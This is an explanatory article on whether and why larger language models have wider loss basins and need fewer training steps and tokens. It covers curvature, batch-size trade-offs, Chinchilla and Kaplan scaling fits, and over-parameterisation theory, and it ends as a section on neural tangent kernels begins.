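# Model size, the width of the loss basin and the speed of gradient descent

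## What does it mean to say that a larger model has a wider basin and learns faster?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a dataset. Networks with more parameters usually reach a given quality of fit after fewer updates, and from fewer examples, than smaller networks of the same design. This is somewhat surprising, since a larger network has more parameters to set.

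One explanation for why larger models learn faster is that extra parameters widen the basins in the loss landscape. The loss landscape is like a map on which each place is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the network's error at that setting. A basin is a low-lying region around a trained network. According to this explanation, wider basins let training reach low ground more easily and descend faster. Both "wide" and "fast" have several meanings, and the explanation can be right on one meaning and wrong on another.

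### Training a very small model

*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a complete language model on about 32,000 first names with 200 lines of Python. The program splits each name into tokens, the units of text that a language model operates on. The 27 tokens here are the 26 lowercase letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. Commercial models use pieces of words and have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens. Given the letters so far, the model computes the probability that each of the 27 tokens comes next.

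Karpathy's model does so with 4,192 parameters, which start out random. Most of them are weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is the network's width. Karpathy's model represents each token by 16 numbers. With 32 it would have 14,528 parameters, because most of the weights are in tables whose size grows with the square of the width. Models grow mainly by increasing the width and adding layers.

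The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the program averages this over the name. Guessing uniformly among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3, and perfect prediction gives zero. The loss of Karpathy's model falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of 9 per cent on the right token, compared with less than 4 per cent for guessing.

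The loss falls over 1,000 steps. In each step the program computes the loss on one name and then the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter alone moved slightly. Karpathy illustrates this with the formula L = ab + a, where a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient with respect to a is 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004. The program then moves all the parameters to lower the loss. In plain gradient descent, each parameter changes by the learning rate, η, times its gradient, with the sign reversed. Karpathy uses Adam, a common variant that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and adjusts its step accordingly, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and declines steadily to zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to mechanics, with a model moving through the space of its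 parameters in discrete jumps much as an object moves through physical space under forces.

A batch is the set of examples used in one training step. Karpathy's batch is a single name, whereas production runs use millions of tokens per step. The gradient computed on a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, and larger batches give less noisy estimates.

### Fewer steps, fewer tokens, less computing

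"Learning faster" may mean reaching a stated loss in fewer steps (steps-to-loss) or with fewer training tokens (tokens-to-loss). The two measures are proportional at a fixed batch size, but not when the batch size varies. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model for 20,480 steps each, with batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches made faster progress per step but slower progress per token. The largest-batch run used some 160 billion tokens, about sixteen times as many as the smallest-batch run.

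A model that reaches a result from few examples is sample-efficient, but it may still take more computation to train. In a network like Karpathy's, nearly every weight takes part in a multiplication for every token, so the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a model with ten times the parameters reaches the same loss from a third of the tokens, it is three times as sample-efficient but takes more than three times as much computation to train. Developers with a fixed computing budget therefore have to decide how to divide it between model size and training tokens.

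### A bowl with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the loss L = ½(20x² + y²). The loss surface is an elongated bowl with its lowest point at x = y = 0, steep along x and gentle along y. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has 20 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two numbers are the matrix's eigenvalues, and they are the curvatures along x and y. The larger, 20, is the sharpness, and their sum, 21, is the Hessian trace.

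The size of a basin depends on the tolerance we choose. If a loss within 0.1 of the best counts as low, the basin is an ellipse that extends 0.1 from the centre along x and about 0.45 along y. In general, the basin extends √(2ε/λ) from the centre along an eigenvector of the Hessian, where ε is the tolerance and λ is the curvature in that direction, so for a bowl "wide" and "gently curved" mean the same thing.

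Sharpness limits the learning rate. The gradient along x is 20x, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 20η. Once η exceeds 0.1, this factor falls below −1, and each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In general, η must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness. Zhou and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for optimisers that rescale the gradient by a fixed matrix, using the curvature after rescaling. Adam does something similar, though its rescaling changes during training.

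Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to both parameters raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace. With σ = 0.1, the increase is about 0.1.

### Billions of dimensions

A random nudge usually has a fair-sized component along the steep direction when there are two parameters, but almost none when there are billions. For example, a bowl might have a million parameters, one with a curvature of 20 and the rest with a curvature of 0.001. A random move of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005, because the increase depends on the average curvature. A move of the same length along the steep direction raises it by 10. The bowl therefore looks extremely wide when probed at random, but the largest stable learning rate is still 0.1, as in the two-parameter case.

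Real language models show a contrast of this kind. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) move a trained model's parameters along random directions and along the most harmful direction they can find. The model's abilities hold steady for some distance along random directions before collapsing, but they collapse almost at once along the worst direction. The landscape has a flat floor with an abrupt edge when its height is a benchmark score, which counts each answer as right or wrong, but it is smooth when its height is the training loss. A basin in task performance and a basin in loss are therefore related, but their widths can differ.

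Picturing the loss landscape as separate bowls is a simplification. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) argue that intuitions about hills and valleys in two dimensions often fail for neural networks. They model the low-loss region as a set of intersecting wedges, each very long in most directions and thin in comparatively few. From a point close to a wedge, the loss rises at about the same rate in random directions, so the surroundings look like a round well even if the point is not a minimum. The loss may stay low over long distances in directions that were not sampled. A quadratic bowl is a good approximation only near a minimum, and the curvature around a model changes as training moves it. Another pitfall in measuring basin width is choosing which sizes of disturbance to treat as equal in a small and a large model.

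### Why gradient sizes do not compare directly

A parameterisation is the rule by which initial weights, outputs and learning rates scale as a network grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, express it as three choices that depend on the width: a multiplier on each stored weight, the spread of the random starting values, and the learning rate. They show that changing all three together can change the size of the gradients while leaving the network's outputs the same at every step of training. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives an example from trained language models, where two tables of weights affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one table by a number c and dividing the other by c changes no prediction, but it divides the first table's gradient by c and multiplies the second's by c. Curvature also depends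 on the choice of units, so measuring x in units a tenth as large reduces the curvature along x a hundredfold. Under the standard parameterisation, gradients also change systematically with size. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), each hidden neuron's contribution shrinks in proportion to the width while the gradient at the output layer grows with it. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) concludes that the learning rate therefore needs retuning whenever the width changes. Under maximal update parameterisation, or μP, the best learning rate stays nearly the same across widths. We therefore learn very little about either a large or a small model from the fact that the large one has smaller gradients, unless we know how each was scaled.

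### The hypothesis as a chain

The geometric explanation consists of three claims, each of which leans on the one before:

(a) Adding parameters widens the region of low loss.

(b) A wider region permits larger stable steps, or more progress with each step.

(c) This is why larger models need fewer steps and fewer examples to reach a given loss.

Chen and colleagues claim (a) for language models, measuring width by benchmark scores under random disturbance. This does not settle (b) or (c), because each link can hold or fail independently of the others.

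A wider basin does not necessarily allow faster descent. In the million-parameter bowl, the width in random directions does not determine the curvature of the single steep direction that caps the learning rate. In the two-parameter bowl, gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate needs about 46 steps to bring both x and y within 1 per cent of their starting distance from the bottom. Cutting both curvatures tenfold widens the bowl in every direction, but descent still takes about 46 steps because the stable learning rate rises tenfold while the gradients shrink tenfold. If instead only the steep curvature falls, from 20 to 2, five steps are enough. The number of steps depends on the condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and a basin can widen a great deal without changing that ratio.

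A larger network could also make more progress per step without having a wider basin. Gradients from different examples may partly cancel one another, and this gradient interference might be weaker in a larger network.

Claim (c) is about causes, and it doesn't follow from (a) and (b) even if both are true. A small model has a capacity floor, a loss below which it does not go however much data it sees, and its progress slows as it approaches that floor. A larger model with a lower floor would then reach the same loss sooner, whatever the shape of its basin. A larger model may also take fewer steps without using fewer examples, if its larger steps work only with larger, less noisy batches. Finally, researchers typically measure the basin around a model that has finished training, whereas the speed of training depends on the parts of the loss surface the model crosses before then.

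### Training from scratch and adapting a trained model

The claim that larger models learn faster can refer to two situations, which are easily confused. In pretraining, or training from scratch, the parameters start at random values and the loss starts at the level of random guessing. In adaptation, often called fine-tuning, a developer trains a pretrained model further, for example on curated conversations. Karpathy points out that the algorithm can stay the same, with only the training documents replaced.

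Pretraining may move a model's parameters a long way through regions of varying curvature. Adaptation starts at the bottom of a basin that pretraining produced, so it matters whether parameters suited to the new task lie nearby and whether the model keeps its old abilities as it moves towards them. Chen and colleagues describe a broad basin of basic language ability that forms in pretraining, and basins for particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding or safe behaviour, that form near it during later training. They argue that further training that stays inside a basin should preserve the corresponding ability.

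A wide basin around a finished model is therefore fairly direct evidence that the model adapts easily. It is evidence about pretraining speed only if we also assume that the landscape already favoured the larger model early in training, when both models were still far from any basin. A large model could adapt quickly because its basin is wide but pretrain quickly for different reasons.

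## Do larger models really need fewer steps and fewer tokens to reach the same loss?

Larger language models reach a given loss in fewer steps and from fewer tokens, provided they have plenty of fresh text to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent the vocabulary. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step. They recorded when each model reached various fixed losses. The number of steps fell steeply with model size, and the number of tokens fell by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest model that could reach a given loss and a very large one. That factor is an extreme, because a model that can only just reach a loss gets there very slowly.

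The larger models needed fewer steps even though their learning rates were lower. They diverged at learning rates that small models tolerated, and Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb gives a rate of about 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.00035 for a billion. If a wider basin permits larger steps, as in claim (b), we would expect larger models to tolerate higher rates. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the largest stable learning rate depends on the parameterisation. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that width affected it through the scale of the initial weights.

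### Trading steps for tokens

The number of steps a model needs depends on its batch size, so a single run at each size does not show how many steps the larger model saves. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models fit a simple relation:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E the number of examples (in this case tokens) that a model uses to reach a given loss. Smin is the smallest possible number of steps, which a model approaches when its batches are so large that the gradient has almost no noise. Emin is the smallest possible number of examples, which a model approaches with very small batches. No batch size achieves both. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin, and a model that trains at this size uses twice the minimum of each. With a batch a tenth as large, it uses 11 times the minimum number of steps but only 1.1 times the minimum number of tokens,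 and with a batch ten times the critical size, these two multiples are reversed.

In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) derive this trade-off from a quadratic approximation of the loss. In one step with learning rate η, the slope lowers the loss by η|G|², where G is the true gradient. Curvature and gradient noise raise it by ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B), where H is the Hessian, B is the batch size and Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients. With the best learning rate for each batch size, one step with an unlimited batch lowers the loss by the same amount as 1 + Bnoise/B steps with a batch of size B, where Bnoise = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG. The critical batch size is approximately Bnoise.

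The Hessian appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction. If a larger model had the same gradients as a smaller one but a landscape that was flatter by the same factor in every direction, each of its steps would lower the loss by more, but its critical batch size would be the same. Critical batch size measurements alone therefore cannot confirm or rule out a wider basin.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size, Emin/Smin, at two model sizes. They found that it depended on the loss the model had reached, doubling for every 13 per cent fall in the loss, and not directly on the number of parameters. If that is right, a large and a small model have the same Emin/Smin at the same loss, so a model that needs a fifth of the steps also needs a fifth of the tokens.

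### A worked example

A formula from the Chinchilla project allows us to put numbers on the saving in tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (E here is a constant, not the number of examples.) The loss is in nats, the unit that results from taking natural logarithms, and 2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 10 per cent on the right token.

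As D grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the loss approaches E + A/N^α. This is the capacity floor of a model with N parameters. To find how many tokens a model needs, we subtract the floor from the target loss and solve for D:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The first published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these, the loss floor is about 2.04 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.85 for one with 10 billion. A target loss of 2.3 is 0.256 above the small model's floor and 0.448 above the large model's. The ratio of these gaps is 1.75, and raising it to the power 1/0.28 shows that the small model needs 7.4 times as many tokens, about 280 billion compared with 38 billion. Each token takes ten times as much computation in the large model, so reaching the target takes 35 per cent more computation in total.

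These constants contain errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a published chart, and found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Unlike the original fit, they agree with Hoffmann's other two methods, which put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

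| Constants | Floor, 1B | Floor, 10B | Tokens to 2.3, 1B | Tokens to 2.3, 10B | Saving in tokens | Total computation, 10B against 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.04 | 1.85 | 280 billion | 38 billion | 7.4 times | 35% more |
| Published, unrounded | 2.05 | 1.86 | 203 billion | 26 billion | 7.7 times | 29% more |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.17 | 1.98 | 344 billion | 26 billion | 13 times | 24% less |

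The larger model needs far fewer tokens with every version of the constants, but it doesn't always need less total compute. The two models need the same compute at a loss of about 2.26 with the published constants and 2.32 with the refitted ones. The small model needs less above that loss and the large one needs less below it, so at the target of 2.3 the published constants favor the small model and the refitted ones favor the large one. The refit is also uncertain. If E alone rose or fell by its standard error of 0.03, the saving in tokens would be 21 or 9 times instead of 13.

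The saving also depends heavily on the target loss. With the refitted constants, the 10-billion model needs 3.6 times fewer tokens to reach a loss of 2.5, 13 times fewer to reach 2.3 and more than 350 times fewer to reach 2.2, and the small model can never get below 2.17. In *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size*, Shuai, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to their own models, which used different data and a different tokenizer. With their constants, the saving at 2.3 is only about 2.9 times, because 2.3 is much further above the lowest loss each model can reach. They also estimate that a 1-billion model needs 15 trillion tokens to match a 2.6-billion model trained on 1 trillion.

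Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, with Kaplan's favouring much larger models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving vocabulary tables out of the parameter count, which matters most in small models. Hoffmann's reported model sizes also do not match the listed architectures, but according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the main results hold under all three plausible ways of counting the parameters. Neither problem affects the finding that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

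### A lower floor or a faster descent?

In the Chinchilla formula, the 10-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.3 with fewer tokens than the 1-billion-parameter model only because its floor is lower. The model size N appears only in the term A/N^α, and the data term B/D^β is the same for every model. With the refitted constants, the larger model's loss is therefore 0.197 lower at any given number of tokens, and one more token lowers both losses by the same amount.

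Kaplan and colleagues found the same structure when they fitted loss against steps. Their formula is L = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/Smin)^0.76, where Nc = 6.5 × 10¹³ and Sc = 2,100. The step term doesn't depend on model size, but the floor falls as models grow. A model with 100 million parameters has a floor of 2.80 and needs about 17,800 noise-free steps to reach a loss of 3.0, while a model with a billion parameters has a floor of 2.35 and needs about 3,700.

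Since one step term fitted all model sizes, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues is roughly independent of model size. They reasoned that the loss may be roughly quadratic late in training, in which case the shape of the loss curve reflects how the curvatures are distributed. Their suggestion would contradict claim (a), at least for the kind of width that affects training speed. But they inferred it from loss curves without measuring the Hessian, and the fits were poor early in training.

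The fitted floor, A/N^α, may not measure a network's capacity, because it is the loss that training approaches, which need not be the lowest loss a network of that size could express. If gradient descent got stuck more often in small networks, or had more trouble reaching their good regions, their fitted floor would rise in the same way. The fit shows that increasing model size mostly shifts the loss curve down, but that shift could still have a geometric cause. The floors are also extrapolations. Losses at different sizes can already differ after only 32 steps, when no model is near its floor.

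There is now good evidence that increasing model size does more than shift the loss curve downward. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that size and data act separately by estimating how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. The estimates came from a grid of 404 training runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters and didn't assume a formula. In an additive formula like Chinchilla's, this change is zero. In the training runs, it was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that increasing size and data together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

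They then raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on the 404 runs and on a second grid of 134 runs. The new formula also predicted unseen runs better, reducing the average error for the largest models and datasets on the second grid from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. When k is below 1, each additional token lowers the loss of a larger model more than that of a smaller one. With the second grid's constants, one more token at 100 billion tokens lowers the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model about 1.6 times as much as that of a 1-billion-parameter model.

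Larger models use data faster in this sense, but the effect is modest next to the savings in the worked example, and it varies between datasets. On the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of runs on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the simple additive formula did about as well. Even with the power k, model size affects the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss only through A/N^α. Solving the new formula for D gives the old solution with L − E replaced by (L − E)^(1/k).

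The average loss can hide differences between kinds of text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that on frequent tasks, greater size only improves sample efficiency, whereas on rare tasks the smaller models' losses level off, each at a different value.

### What stays the same as models grow

More recent work has replaced Kaplan's claim that the critical batch size follows the loss. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) defined the critical batch size as the one at which a model needs 20 per cent more tokens than at the most efficient batch size. They trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters. When they increased model size and data together, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of model size. When they kept the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, it grew only as N^0.087, or about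 20 per cent for an eightfold larger model. When they fixed the model size and increased the data, it grew about as much as when they increased both.

This does not fit well with a rule based on the loss alone. With 3.07 billion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla formula puts the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model about 11 per cent below that of a 151-million-parameter model. Kaplan's rule would then give the larger model a critical batch size about 1.7 times as large, not 1.2 times. The two teams used different data and definitions, so the comparison is rough. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, which covers models that generate text by removing noise from a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. They found that the best batch size depended on the number of training tokens, hardly at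 all on model size, and not on the target loss.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, brings steps, batch size and model size into one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

M is the number of tokens in a batch and K is the number of steps, so the total number of tokens, D, is M × K. The formula has a best batch size for each token budget, whereas Kaplan's relation implies that the smallest possible batch always uses the fewest tokens, which is not true of the optimisers in common use. On 246 runs, Schaipp's best batch size was M = 0.667 × D^0.566. It is the same for every model size by construction, because the model size, N, appears in a separate term.

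Schaipp reports that the number of steps needed to reach a target loss, as a function of batch size, is almost unchanged when models grow from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It would be easy to conclude that larger models do not save steps. But in this calculation, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues that it reproduces, each model has its own target, namely the loss that a model of its size should reach after 3.07 billion tokens. The larger model's target is lower. Solving the formula for K shows what happens:

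K = [(L − E − A/N^α)/C − B/(C × M^β)]^(−1/γ)

If the target loss L is the same for both models, the larger one needs fewer steps because L is further above its floor. If L instead falls by as much as the floor does, model size drops out of the equation. The steps, batches and tokens needed to get within a given distance of a model's own floor therefore don't depend on its size. This extends the earlier point about parallel curves, which covered only tokens.

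Schaipp tested whether the step and batch terms are the same at every model size by fitting a separate formula to each size. The shared formula predicted held-out runs slightly better on one dataset, and the separate formulas did on a second. On the first dataset, the shared formula also gave an irreducible loss of E ≈ 0, which is impossible for real text because some of it is unpredictable. The best model size it implied differed widely from that of a direct Chinchilla fit. The shared formula is more reliable as a guide to batch size than as a description of the effect of model size.

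If the best batch size grows with the token budget, a larger model reduces the number of steps by a smaller factor than the number of tokens. With the refitted constants, the 10-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs 26 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model needs 344 billion, about 13 times as many. Schaipp's rule gives batches of about 0.53 million tokens for the larger model and 2.3 million for the smaller one, so the larger model takes roughly 50,000 steps and the smaller one 150,000, three times as many. These figures are only rough because the example combines formulas from different sets of runs.

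### When a model learns each token

Formulas for the average loss do not show which predictions improve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. They did more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a single token usually stays high at first, drops over a short stretch, and then stays low. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each trajectory and called the midpoint of the drop the token's learning time. In three runs with different random starting values, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, which suggests that the timing depends much more on the token than on chance in the optimisation.

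The drops had similar shapes, but many tokens were learned early and a long tail were learned late. Combining the number of tokens whose loss drops at each moment with one standard drop shape closely reproduced the measured speed at which the average loss falls. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the sum of many abrupt improvements.

They repeated the analysis with model size in place of training time, using 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. A token's "learning time" here is the model size at which its loss drops, and the spread of these sizes again accounted for the curve. This suggests that a larger model has a lower loss after the same amount of text because it gets more of the hard tokens right, not because it predicts every token slightly better.

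This could mean that small models have no room for the rarer patterns, but it could also mean that they learn them more slowly. After 10 billion tokens, a small model that has not learned a token may be unable to learn it or may just need more training. Telling these apart would require following the same tokens through training at several sizes to see whether the loss on the late ones eventually drops in the small models. Wang and colleagues also sped up training slightly by changing only the choice of data. They gave more weight to passages whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stretch of training, which made the loss on test passages fall 11 per cent faster.

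### When the text runs out

All the results so far assume a steady supply of new text. When text is scarce, a model has to go through it several times, and a large model may start to memorise it, which raises the loss on unseen text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, which is very little for models of this size. They used a standard recipe and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes at each size. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

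They then also tuned weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so discourages memorising. The best values they found were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, from about 3.8 at 150 million parameters to about 3.5 at 1.4 billion, by their fitted curve. The standard recipe would need about twice as much text to match the best 1.4-billion model. Larger models can therefore get more out of a fixed text, but only with regularisation that suits their size. If an experiment gives every model the same weight decay, extra parameters could easily seem to stop helping, or to do harm, because the setting doesn't suit the larger models.

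Kim and colleagues also found that extra parameters helped more when divided among several models than when put into one large model. They trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models gave better results than the researchers' fitted curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size. Each model descended its own 300-million-dimensional landscape, so the gain from tripling the parameters did not depend on a wider basin. Kim and colleagues then generated text with eight of these models and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83 per cent of the improvement, so a network of that size could express a much better solution than training on the original 200 million tokens alone had produced.

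## Why might extra parameters speed up gradient descent, in theory?

When a model trains with the squared loss, the speed of gradient descent depends on a matrix that is a sum with one term for each parameter. This gives a precise reason to expect larger models to train faster, although the speedup does not always come from a wider basin.

Suppose a model with m parameters makes predictions on n examples. The residual of an example is the prediction minus the target, and the loss L is half the sum of the squared residuals. The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each example and a column for each parameter, whose entries are how fast each prediction changes as each parameter moves. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, where r is the list of residuals. Its squared length is therefore

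‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr, with K = JJᵀ.

K has a row and a column for each example. An entry of K measures how much a small gradient step on one example moves the prediction on another. The product rᵀKr is at least λmin, the smallest eigenvalue of K, times the squared length of r, which is 2L. So

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2 λmin(K) L.

An inequality of this form is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It rules out points where the loss is high but the gradient is zero. As long as λmin stays positive, the loss falls exponentially. With very small steps, it falls at least as fast as e^(−2λmin·t), where t is the learning rate η times the number of steps. With larger steps, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλmin, provided η is at most 1 divided by the sharpness. At the largest such learning rate, the speed depends on the ratio of the sharpness to λmin, which is again a condition number.

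K is also a sum over parameters, in which each column g of the Jacobian contributes the matrix ggᵀ. Because ggᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, adding a parameter cannot lower any eigenvalue of K, provided the existing parameters keep the same effects on the predictions. This is the basic theoretical reason to expect extra parameters to speed up descent. However, the largest eigenvalue also grows, and it limits the learning rate.

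### Many identical weights

The simplest case has one example and a model whose output is the sum of m weights, all starting at zero. Every weight affects the output equally, so K is the number m. A gradient step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηm. With a learning rate of 0.01, the residual takes about 458 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value with one weight, 44 steps with ten weights, and a single step with a hundred. With 190 weights, the output overshoots at every step, and the residual again takes 44 steps to shrink that much. Above 200 weights, training diverges.

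The large speedup from extra parameters appears because the learning rate is held fixed. At the best learning rate, 1/m, every model needs exactly one step, so one weight at a learning rate of 1 does as well as a hundred weights at 0.01.

Adding weights narrows the basin in the only direction that changes the loss. When all m weights move together, the curvature is m, so the bowl is a hundred times as sharp with a hundred weights as with one. Descent is faster because the slope is steeper, which is the opposite of the mechanism in claim (b). In the other m − 1 directions, the changes in the weights cancel out and the loss stays the same. The nearest solution is also closer to the starting point, because each weight has to supply only 1/m of the target. With a hundred weights, it is a tenth as far away as with one.

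Dividing the output by √m removes the whole effect, because K is then 1 for every m. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) use this kind of scaling for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, and point out that it lets the same scale of learning rate work at every width.

### Random features

Larger models have some benefits that tuning the learning rate cannot provide. Suppose a model computes m fixed random features of each of n examples, drawn independently from a normal distribution and divided by √m, and learns one weight per feature. For large n and m, a standard result on random matrices implies that the eigenvalues of K lie between about (1 − √(n/m))² and (1 + √(n/m))². *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) also relies on this result. Because the model is linear in its weights, these eigenvalues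 are also the non-zero curvatures of the loss.

| Features per example | Gentlest non-zero curvature | Sharpness | Condition number | Steps to cut every part of the residual to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 3.8 | about 1,760 | about 4,060 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 2.9 | 34 | 79 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 | 21 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 3 |

The step counts use the best fixed learning rate for each model size, so the smaller models could not match the larger ones through tuning alone. The gain from extra parameters is largest just above one feature per example and soon levels off, since every model needs at least one step.

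The table partly supports claims (a) and (b). As the number of features per example rises from 2 to 16, the sharpness nearly halves, which permits larger steps. But most of the improvement comes from the gentlest curvature, which rises more than sixfold. The basin therefore becomes rounder, but narrower in its gentlest directions.

In this model, a better condition number and weaker gradient interference are the same thing. With few features, two examples may have similar rows in the Jacobian, so a step that corrects one prediction disturbs the other. With many random features, the rows are almost perpendicular, and each example can be corrected nearly independently. An experiment on this model therefore could not attribute the speed-up to conditioning rather than interference, or the reverse. Real networks learn their features, which are far from independent, so the table is not a forecast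 for language models.

### Flat directions and connected minima

Fitting n examples exactly means solving n equations in m unknowns, the model's parameters. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, explain that when the model is over-parameterised (m > n), the solutions typically form one or more continuous surfaces of dimension m − n. At any point on such a surface, the Hessian of the loss has at least m − n zero eigenvalues. With fewer parameters than examples, minima are usually isolated points, and the loss rises in every direction around them.

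Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, reached the same count by replacing each neuron's fixed function with a polynomial, which turns the fitting conditions into polynomial equations. They also trained an image classifier with 188,810 parameters on 50,000 pictures until it was close to a minimum. Four times, they added a little noise to its weights and resumed training, and each run led to a different solution. Averaging two nearby networks gave a network with a similar error, but averaging two distant ones raised the error. They conjectured that the landscape is a collection of basins, each with a flat floor.

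A very small network shows how extra parameters can join separate minima. Xu and colleagues use the loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)², in which two weights multiply to give the output. The solutions form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them crosses a point where the product is zero and the loss is ½. Adding a second pair of weights makes the output x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0, we can gradually lower the first pair to 0 while raising the second pair to 1, then lower the first pair to −1 while returning the second to 0. The output can be kept at 1 along this whole path, so the loss stays at zero and the minima form a single connected surface.

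These surfaces are usually curved, so the loss is not convex even very close to a solution. Liu and colleagues therefore base their theory on the PL condition, which does not require convexity. They also argue that extra parameters make points where λmin is zero rarer, because the set of such points typically has m − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. In the example with x₁ and x₂, λmin is x₁² + x₂², which is zero only at the origin.

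Flat directions may speed up descent indirectly, because a larger surface of solutions may pass closer to the starting point, as in the example with identical weights. They have no direct effect, since the gradient has no component along them. Liao and Poggio argue that gradient descent with noisy batches is more likely to find flat minima than sharp ones, but their argument is about which minimum training finds, not how quickly.

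### Convergence theorems for wide networks

In a neural network, K changes as the weights move, so λmin may not stay positive even if it starts positive. Theorists deal with this by making the network very wide, so that each weight needs to move only slightly and K stays almost constant. K is called the neural tangent kernel in this setting.

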